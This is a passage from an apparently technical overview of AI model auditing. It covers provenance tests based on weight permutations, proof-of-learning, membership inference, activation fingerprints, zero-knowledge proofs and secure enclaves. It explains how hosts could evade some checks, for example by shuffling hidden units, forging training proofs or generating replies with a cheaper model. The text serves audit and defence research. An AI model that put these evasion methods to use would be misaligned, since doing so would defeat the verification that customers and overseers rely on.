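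A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order of units, because fine-tuning changes each unit's weights without moving the units. Suppose someone fine-tunes the loan network slightly. Unit A's incoming weights go from (2, −1) to (2.1, −0.9), and unit B's from (−1, 2) to (−1.1, 2). The sum of the squared differences between parent and copy is 0.03. If the auditor swaps the parent's units before comparing, the sum is 36.63, so the copy clearly matches the original order better.

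This toy network is too small for a convincing test. It has only two orderings, so an unrelated model would have a 50% chance of matching the original order better. In a real network the auditor can draw as many random reorderings as she likes. Suppose she draws 99 and compares each with the suspect model, along with the original. If the models are independent, the original is just one of 100 equally likely orderings, and its chance of being the best match is 1 in 100. If none of the 99 reorderings matches as well as the original, the p-value is therefore 0.01. In general, if *k* of *T* reorderings match at least as well as the original, and there are no exact ties, then

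p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

The p-value is exact because it follows from the symmetry of the units and doesn't rely on a statistical model of typical weights. It is valid for any measure of similarity and any training data, and it requires assumptions about the training of only one of the two models. A developer who suspects a competitor of copying can run the test by reordering the units of her own model, and a low p-value will be valid whatever the competitor did.

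An auditor who compared one suspect with 100 unrelated models would expect about one p-value of 0.01 or lower by chance, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the suspect is 99% likely to be a copy. More reorderings allow lower p-values, but each takes another comparison of billions of weights, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once, and measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. For a copy, most units pair with the unit in the same position. They then calculate the p-value with a known formula and combine the results from all the layers.

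### How well it works on known families

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's language model Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the shortcut gave extremely small p-values for all 69. The table shows some results for Llama 2 7B from the version with 99 reorderings. The last column compares the models' outputs on a logarithmic scale, where lower numbers mean the two models predict more similar text.

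| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Descends from it? | p-value | Difference in outputs (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first version) | No | 0.98 | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | 0.63 | −10.40 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | −10.87 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | −10.62 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | −10.24 |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | 0.01 | −10.34 |

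All four descendants get the lowest p-value that 99 reorderings allow. This includes Llemma, whose developers trained it on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), over a third of the amount that Meta used for Llama 2. Outputs are a much less reliable guide to a model's origin, since the model whose outputs are closest to Llama 2's is the first Llama, which Meta trained separately.

An auditor with only black-box access can still narrow the search for a model's parent by comparing outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a test on five models that DeepSeek had made by further training existing ones. Among 33 candidates, the true parent ranked first in one case and second in the other four. For one model, the closest match was a sibling with a different parent.

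The tests can also help check the origin of a leaked model. Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with Llama 2 70B. The p-value was too small for the computer to represent, so Miqu was not independent of Llama 2. The p-value was 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design but a separate origin.

Someone who knows about the exact test can evade it by shuffling the model's hidden units after fine-tuning. The model behaves as before, but its units are no longer in the same order as the parent's. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that works despite shuffling. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The auditor pairs the units of one model with those of the other using the first set of weights, then pairs them again using the second. If the models are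 related, the two pairings match.

This more robust test has no proof that its p-values are exact. In practice, they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs, as they should be for a valid test, and were near zero for the related pairs. The test still detected the relationship after Zhu and colleagues replaced a layer's hidden units and trained the new ones from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta kept when cutting that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

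Neither test shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Both tests also count a model as independent if it started from random weights and was then trained on another model's answers, which is called distillation. A company could therefore take much of what a competitor's model had learned and still pass. Bin Adil and Aamir say their own tool can't detect distillation either.

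One tool compares small samples of two models' weights and gives a probability that one derives from the other. On 15 models with documented origins, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one, with no false positives. It can also help with quantized models. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, where 1 means identical up to scale, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. High similarity is good evidence of origin, but unlike a matching hash, it doesn't rule out a small deliberate change.

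### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks and runs only some of them for each piece of text. HonestAGI suspected "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model to make the sub-networks and then continues training.

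In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues compared models using four weight matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of the network that combines information from different words. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely the weights spread. Plotting this figure from the first layer to the last gives a curve for each type of matrix, and they measured how well the curves of two models correlate. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

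HonestAGI also checked the method on models whose origin was public. The curves of Llama 3.1 70B and a version that NVIDIA had fine-tuned were nearly identical. A mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models also strongly resembled its parent. TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that HonestAGI pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code as further evidence.

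Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that it had developed Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab said that using open-source code was standard practice and that it had kept the copyright notices as the licences required. This is a reasonable answer to the point about the notice, since code that runs a model can be reused without its weights. Some commentators on Chinese forums also objected that standard deviations were not enough to show that two models are related. By 7 July HonestAGI's analysis was no longer on GitHub, and Alibaba had not commented.

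The correlation of 0.927 is striking, but nobody had established how often two independent models would score that high, and 12 models are a small basis for comparison. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues went further than their evidence when they accused Huawei of possible fabrication. They also wrote that core contributors were probably aware of misconduct, but correlated curves cannot show what individual employees knew.

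Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested the same measure in *Who Built This Model?*, a study of more than 110 pairs of models. The measure gave high scores to models that share a parent, which supports HonestAGI's use of it. But its scores for independent models overlapped substantially with those for different-sized models from the same series, so a fairly high score can have several explanations. Chen and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix. If the weights average close to zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so any improvement may come mostly from the other parts of the network that the replacement includes.

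According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the calculations during the dispute. They concluded from it that a false accusation is the worst mistake a tool for testing a model's origin can make. Their tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, and shows how unrelated models score.

HonestAGI's evidence was strong enough to justify asking Huawei for its training records, but not to settle whether Pangu was derived from Qwen. The test by Zhu and colleagues would compare the two models better, because it can work even when the models have different designs or a copier has tried to hide the copying. Huawei could also let an auditor examine the earliest saved versions of Pangu. If Pangu was trained from scratch, the weights in these versions should look almost random and show no relation to Qwen's.

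### Proving what went into training

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, as evidence of a model's origin. The developer keeps a series of checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. An auditor picks a checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next one. She has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

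Jia and colleagues reasoned that because training is hard to run backwards, someone who had stolen a finished model would need at least as much computation to invent a believable training history as to train the model honestly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that this was wrong. They could alter almost any data point until training on it appeared to produce the checkpoint they wanted, which let them make a valid-looking proof with much less computation than an honest one requires. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) criticized the scheme further. A later version, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), assumes that cheaters are rational and so aims to make cheating unprofitable. That may suit its intended use, paying people for useful computation, but a company hiding illegal data could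 have reasons to cheat at a loss.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes methods meant to let a developer convince an outsider that particular data produced particular weights. One method requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. The developer then can't try many seeds and pick a convenient one, or pass off another model's weights as randomly chosen starting weights.

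Another of their tools uses the fact that models temporarily overfit, doing especially well on data they have just seen. If, according to the records, a model trained on a batch of articles between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should show this short-lived improvement on those articles. An auditor can look for it without repeating the training. In their experiments, these checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. This is encouraging, but given the history of proof-of-learning, someone may still find new attacks.

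### Membership inference as evidence

An auditor without training records may try membership inference, which predicts from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes the simplest method. Training reduces a model's error, or loss, on the training examples, so an example with an unusually low loss is more likely to have been one of them.

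Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a test for whether a model was trained on a particular example is convincing evidence only if its false-positive rate is low. This rate is the chance that the test gives a positive result for a model that never saw the example. Measuring it would require training the same model many times without the example and testing each version. This is far too expensive for a large commercial model, and outsiders don't know what else was in the training data. White-box access doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor still has only one model to examine.

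Some researchers have instead tried to estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on texts written after the model's training ended, which can't have been in its training data. But newer texts differ from older ones. A model may have a lower loss on an article about a hurricane in 2014 than on one about a balloon in 2023 because its training data contained more about the world of 2014. Even if the texts were perfectly comparable, this approach would measure the false-positive rate on other texts, which can differ from the rate on the text in question. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain article would have a low loss on it, but that none would on any of the newer articles. Testing the newer articles would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this article is 50%.

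Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts avoids the difference in dates. However, other websites may have quoted the published version. A model trained on those websites would assign that version a higher probability than the drafts, even if the article itself was not in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues do think some evidence about training data is sound. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Someone could later rank all the possible numbers by the model's loss on them. If the model never saw the article or its number, the true number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is then at most *k/N*, or 1 in 100 million for the top 10 out of a billion. As in the reordering test, the evidence is strong because a known random process, independent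 of the suspect model, produced the thing being ranked. Hidden statistical marks in the data, known as watermarks, can work similarly.

They also accept extraction, in which someone gets the model to reproduce a long passage of the original text, because a model is very unlikely to do this by chance. But none of these methods helps with an ordinary document that has no random mark and that the model doesn't repeat. For such a document, a positive result from membership inference is best treated as a reason to ask for the training data.

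### Showing that data was not used

Showing that a model was not trained on certain data is harder than showing that it was. A model that can't reproduce a patient's record, and has no unusually low loss on it, may still have been trained on it. Hospitals could put random numbers in their records, and evidence that a model had memorized those numbers would be convincing. A negative result would still be inconclusive, because a model can be trained on a number without memorizing it.

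Developers may need to answer accusations that they trained a model on a particular record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) looks at this problem from the model owner's side. The obvious defence is to let the accuser search the training data, but a search shows only that the record is missing from the data the developer handed over, which may not be everything the developer used. The same limit applies in the EU, where a notified body certifying a high-risk system gets access to the training data early on.

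*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers how to verify that a developer trained only on an approved dataset. A dishonest developer could first train on privately collected data, then continue with the approved dataset and keep records only of the second stage. If the developer committed to a random seed, an auditor could check that the recorded training began from random weights, but she would still have to check everything between that start and the finished model. The paper proposes proof-of-learning for this, but notes that checking every step means repeating the whole training run. Developers may also be unwilling to reveal their checkpoints.

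Checking only a sample takes much less computation but can easily miss a small amount of forbidden data. Suppose the records divide training into 1,000 stretches, and the developer secretly used patient records in one of them. An auditor who repeats 20 stretches at random has a 2% chance of including that one. To have a 95% chance, she would have to repeat 950. Tests for temporary overfitting could reduce the computation needed for each check, but they are better at confirming that listed data was used than at finding unlisted data.

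If an auditor repeated the entire run from the committed seed, using only the listed data, and got exactly the same weights, that would rule out a hidden dataset. In practice, auditors have to allow for small numerical differences, and the attacks on proof-of-learning exploited this kind of tolerance. The listed data could also contain the patient's information in another form, such as a news story about her case or text generated by another model that had been trained on her records. The model might therefore be able to output her diagnosis even if an auditor truthfully reported that the hospital's files were not in the training data.

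## Audit hooks and proofs about a running model

After an auditor approves a model, the company could start running a different one on its servers, and customers would have no easy way to notice. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists changes that a company hosting a model could make without telling anyone: storing the weights with fewer digits to save money, fine-tuning the model to introduce a bias, or adding a hidden system prompt.

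Some differences are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of the companies that host Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version, judging by rough statistics on how the model used software tools. The paper also mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from picking the most likely next words, so some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

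A signature on a model file identifies the file on disk, not the model a server has loaded. To verify the loaded model, an auditor needs access to the running system or evidence that the system produces as it runs.

### Hooks for reading and changing a model

Financial auditors faced a similar problem when companies moved their accounts onto computers. One solution was the embedded audit module, code inside the accounting software that checks each transaction as it happens. If a transaction meets the auditor's conditions, such as being a payment above a certain size, the module copies it to a file for the auditor to review. An audit hook in an AI system works similarly, but it can also change what it reads.

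PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has built-in hooks, which are functions that run whenever the computation reaches a chosen part of the network. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. While the model processes the prompt "The truth is the", a six-line hook sets three units in a middle layer to 10, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

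To use ordinary hooks, a researcher has to run the model herself. NNsight lets her send the experiment to someone else's computer. It converts her code into a graph of operations that records where the experiment reads and writes values in the model's computation. The graph can't contain loops, so an experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass. NNsight then sends the graph as a small text file to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service for American researchers. NDIF's server runs the experiment inside the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

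The weights stay on the server. Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model because each person's changes affect only their own run. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, working remotely was faster than using a dedicated machine for models with at least 3 billion weights.

This is close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. But NDIF hosts only models whose weights are public, not closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt the same design and keep their weights secret. Anthropic already had an internal tool called Garçon, which lets its own researchers attach hooks to large models on a remote cluster. A company offering such a service to outsiders would also have to limit what an experiment can save, since someone who could save each layer's weights could copy the whole model.

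Another weakness of remote hooks as audit evidence is that the auditor can't tell whether any customer uses the model she is testing. The company controls the server, so it could run her experiment on a better-behaved model and send her those results.

### Why systems don't store every activation

A company could leave a hook in place permanently and record everything the model computes. The difficulty is the amount of data. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 values for every token. At 2 bytes per value, that makes

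80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore fills about 1.3 GB, although its text takes up only a few kilobytes. This counts only the output of each layer, and the units inside the layers would add more. Ong and colleagues calculate that storing just the last layer's output for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes. For all 80 layers it would be about 540.

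It is much cheaper to keep the text, settings and exact model version, and recompute the activations if someone asks for them. The EU's logging rules don't require a company to keep the model version, however. A company can also run a probe during the conversation and store only its score, which suits continuous monitoring like OpenAI's with activation probes.

An auditor can rerun the stated model on the recorded text to see what it computes, but this doesn't show that the same model was running at the time. To show that, the system has to record some information about its activations as it runs, and the record has to be small.

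### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

A hash of the activations is too strict to serve as the record. Computers round every number they store, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

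The chips that run language models add millions of numbers, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. The order affects how the results are rounded. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input, with all deliberate randomness switched off. Two computers that both run the model correctly would therefore often produce activations with different hashes.

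TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, fingerprints a model's largest activations because rounding affects them much less than small ones. Once every 32 tokens, it records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. It encodes them as a polynomial, a curve that passes through all 128 points, because this takes 2 bytes per point instead of 6. The resulting fingerprint is 258 bytes long. Storing all the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

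To check a reply, the verifier runs the stated model on the full text and compares its largest values with the fingerprint. Computers store such numbers in two parts, a power of two and some digits. The verifier rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 powers of two differ, or if the digits are too far apart on average. In tests with different chips and software, honest runs differed in at most 28 of the 128. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to always praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used another model. Because of these gaps, the method made no errors in their tests.

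Checking a reply is faster than generating it, because a model writes a reply one token at a time but can process a finished reply all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model whose developers used other people's computers to generate text during training and checked the work with TOPLOC. A check could be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The checkers could also sample batches at random, and the computers' owners lost rewards if a batch failed.

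Random sampling works well against routine cheating. If a host uses a cheaper model for 100 replies and an auditor checks 5% of all replies at random, her chance of catching at least one is over 99%. But if the host changes the model for a single customer's conversation, her chance is only 5%.

Ong and colleagues expect light fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder for TOPLOC to detect than larger changes, and they found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. A host can also cheat by having a small model write the reply, then running the large model once over the finished text to make the fingerprints. These fingerprints would pass even though the large model didn't write the reply. Karvonen and colleagues say such fingerprints prove "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity".

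### Checking the choice of words

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, a method for checking the words a model outputs. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token the model should have picked.

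Rounding still causes occasional disagreements, but they are small. Suppose that by the verifier's calculation "cat" has a total of 7.31 and "dog" has 7.29. If the host's reply contains "dog", the gap is 0.02, and rounding could easily explain it. If the reply contains "fish", which has a total of 4.10, the gap is 3.21 and something is probably wrong. In general, for a claimed token *t* and the verifier's own choice *v*, the gap is

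gap = (score of *v* + noise for *v*) − (score of *t* + noise for *t*).

The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from computers she trusts.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between computers that ran the model as claimed. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, which shows how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. They measured it at a false-positive rate of 1% to keep false alarms rare. Token-DiFR detected a model whose weights were cut to 4 bits with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, about a page of text. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

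A simpler test measures how likely the reply is under the stated model and needs no shared seed. But a host can fool it by adjusting the amount of randomness in a degraded model until its replies look about as likely as they should. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, the simpler test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

Hardware differences are a problem for this method too. If the verifier uses the same type of chip and software as the host, she can detect even the smallest changes that Karvonen and colleagues tried. If she has to accept replies from several types of computer that honest hosts might use, her test becomes less sensitive. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic version of the test then missed a slight increase in randomness and a bug that affected 1% of tokens. Switching from one common software package to another changed this model's results as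 much as using 8-bit memory did. Whoever sets the audit criterion has to decide whether to treat that difference as noise or as a fault.

Karvonen and colleagues also designed an activation fingerprint that compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights after two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than existing fingerprints for the same accuracy. But like TOPLOC, it can't show who chose the words.

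Another approach is to remove the rounding differences. If the software always adds numbers in the same order, the same model on the same hardware gives exactly the same reply, so an auditor can look for any difference. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, now offer this. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to get the same consistency by generating tokens quickly, recomputing them in a fixed order and releasing only those that match. *Vosti* (2026) covers how to specify, implement and verify deterministic replies. But an auditor who uses different chips from the host will probably still need a statistical test.

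An auditor can use these methods on an open model today without the host's help. She sends questions with the randomness turned off, so she needs no seed, and compares the answers with those from her own copy. She has no copy of a closed model, so the company must either let her run the comparison on its premises or prove what it ran without showing her the weights.

### Committing to a model

Such a proof starts with a commitment. The company publishes a hash of the weights file combined with a secret random number. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later present a different file as the one it committed to, because the hash wouldn't match. The random number matters most for small or predictable files. If a hospital published a hash of a patient's record without one, someone could guess the diagnosis, compute the hash and see whether it matched.

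Suppose the auditor examines the weights on the company's premises in March and checks that they match the published commitment. The company could still run a different model in June, so the commitment alone can't prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights. The company could show this in two main ways, with a mathematical proof or with special hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

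A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Take the loan-scoring network with inputs for income and debts. The bank has committed to its six weights and wants to prove that they gave an applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 a score of 2. It could do so as follows:

1. The bank writes every step of the calculation in a table, including A = 4 and B = 1. Fixed rules connect the entries. For example, the score must equal the sum of its parts, and a lookup table gives the result of each max(0, …).
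2. Software turns the table into polynomials. The rules hold for the whole table only if a certain equation between these polynomials is true.
3. The bank commits to the polynomials. Only then does it learn a random point at which it must show that the equation holds.
4. The applicant checks the values at that point. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points out of an enormous number, so a false table would almost certainly fail.

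Extra random numbers hide the rest of the table, so the applicant learns nothing about the weights beyond what she can infer from her score. In practice, software derives the random point from a hash of the commitments, which lets the bank publish the proof once for anyone to check. Cryptographers call a short proof of this type a zk-SNARK.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A developer runs its model on a test set, proves that the model produced each answer, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. A customer who doubts a later answer can ask for proof that it came from weights with the same hash. The developer can answer customers immediately and produce proofs afterwards, or only when challenged.

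The proofs were quick to check but slow to make. For an image classifier with 19,800 weights, each took 3.1 seconds. For a language model with 250,000 weights, proving one token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219 GB key file. Checking that proof took 2.69 seconds. At that rate, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a one-token answer, would take the prover 32 days unless it made the proofs in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B has 32,000 times as many weights as the language model tested.

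Specialised systems do much better. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM took 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B, which has 52,000 times as many weights as that small language model. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof.) A 2,000-token reply would still take weeks. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

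### Proving how a model was trained

A zero-knowledge proof can also cover training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to every item in its training data. It then uses a public source of random numbers to set the training order, so that it can't pick a convenient one, and proves each training step. Finally, it commits to the finished weights. Anyone can then propose an audit, which is a function of the data and the weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it ran the function correctly.

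For small models, this means an auditor no longer has to trust that the developer handed over all its training data. The proof shows that the committed data, and nothing else, turned the starting weights into the finished ones. The calculation uses whole numbers and gives the same result on every computer, so the proof doesn't need the kind of numerical tolerance that attackers exploited in proof-of-learning. However, the developer may start from a public pre-trained model, and the proof doesn't cover how that model was trained.

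Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and anyone could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. Training this way lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The costs of some audits were:

- $10.59 to estimate, to within 1 percentage point, where an item stood in the film recommender's ranking, as a test for censorship
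- $108 to check a training set of 1,020 flower pictures for images resembling a copyright holder's
- $8,456 to train the recommender twice and measure how changing its inputs affected the results

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the last figure with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit for a company in the S&P 500 index. Such a company's own models would probably be far larger than this recommender, so the comparison probably makes ZkAudit look less expensive than it would be. ZkAudit also reveals the model's design and doesn't protect against poisoned data, which is data someone has manipulated to corrupt the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes proving training as substantially harder than proving a model's answers, because training takes far more computation and often involves randomness.

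The audit function can examine the model's internals as well as test its answers. In principle, an auditor could ask the developer to run a probe on the committed model, or to set unit B in the loan network to zero, and to prove the result. She wouldn't need to see any weights. For large language models, these proofs currently take too much computation to be practical, as do proofs of the models' answers.

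### Secure hardware

The alternative is to use a chip to certify the computation. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and holds a secret key, which it uses to sign statements, called attestations, about the software running inside the enclave.

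Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a hash of the software together with the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer encrypts the weights with a key that only the enclave can recover, and the auditor does the same with her test questions and code. Neither sees the other's files.
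3. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. To serve customers, another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its test result.

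The last step lets a customer in June check that her answer came from the model that the auditor tested in March. An enclave can also quantize a model and sign a statement linking the old and new hashes, which helps when signatures no longer match after quantization. Schnabl and colleagues go further and suggest auditing the quantized model as a valid approximation of the full one. Their own results give reason for caution, because the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the 16-bit version scored 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

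The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run language models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a 1,000-token reply would take nine minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give an overhead of 21.7 times in their summary, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. They expected enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but wrote in 2025 that such enclaves couldn't yet span the several GPUs that the largest models need.

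This is slow, but far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* extends the idea to funding decisions, where a rejected applicant or an appeals board may want to know which model assessed the application. Because applicants write the input, the system also has to guard against instructions to the model hidden in their text.

Trusting an enclave means trusting the chip's maker and, increasingly, whoever has the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks that defeated the protections of secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access. An attestation from a server in the developer's own building is therefore weak evidence if the developer is willing to tamper with the server. It is stronger if the machine belongs to a cloud company with no interest in the result. In either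 case, the attestation can expose honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version, and makes cheating harder for anyone who can't physically reach the machine.

Running the same audit on chips from several makers would force a cheat to defeat all of them to fake every result. But it would also give a thief more chances to steal the weights, because breaking into any one enclave would be enough.

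| Method | Who needs the weights | What the auditor has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprints (Ong and colleagues) | Host and auditor | Her own copy of the model and her error thresholds | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus recomputation |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Host and auditor | The same | Nothing extra for the host, plus recomputation |
| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | Developer only | The cryptography and the software | 46 minutes per token for 250,000 weights |
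| Enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | Developer, who loads them into the enclave | The chip's maker and whoever has the machine | About 48 times the cost of a GPU for 8 billion weights |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits where the auditor wants to rely on cryptography alone. It recommends recomputing a sample of the replies for systems that handle a fast stream of requests, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. Proofs take too much computation for today's large language models, so only the other two methods are practical for them.

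### What a proof certifies

All of these methods provide evidence that a certain computation took place, but not that it was worth doing. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In the enclave prototype, the quantized Llama gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts in one safety test. An attestation makes it hard for the developer to change that figure, but it doesn't show a customer how the model would respond to a determined attacker or to a kind of request the test left out.

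If a test's questions are public, the developer can train the model to answer them. The enclave prevents this by hiding them from the developer, but then customers can't see whether the questions were any good. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so customers have to rely on the auditor's and regulator's judgement. South and colleagues note that a score on a secret test means nothing by itself, though it can still be used to compare two models.

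The conclusion also covers only what the commitment or attestation includes, which may be the weights but not the system prompt or the filters.

The same limits apply to tests of a model's internals. A company could prove that an auditor's lie-detecting probe, run on the committed model's activations, correctly classified 95% of a set of statements. The proof would be valid even if most of the false statements contained the word "not" and the probe had learned to detect that word.

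## How intervention experiments test causal claims

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Suppose the loan-scoring network had a third unit, C, that copied the applicant's age, and the network multiplied C by 0 when calculating the score. A probe would read the age from C perfectly, though age never affects anyone's score. The auditor can find this out by intervening. If she changes C from 30 to 60 and leaves A and B alone, the score stays the same.

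Large language models probably contain a lot of information that they don't use for a given task, because they learned from text about almost everything. A model that screens job applicants could therefore contain information about their race without using it to make decisions. To investigate whether it uses race, an auditor could change the names on CVs, train a probe to detect race, or remove the model's internal representation of race and see whether its decisions change. Each method supports a different claim.

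### Changing the names on CVs

Changing the name on a CV takes only black-box access to a model. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) took real CVs of IT workers and made versions of each that differed only in the race and gender suggested by the applicant's name. They asked language models whether to interview each applicant, and measured racial bias as the difference between the shares of Black and White applicants that a model recommended. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

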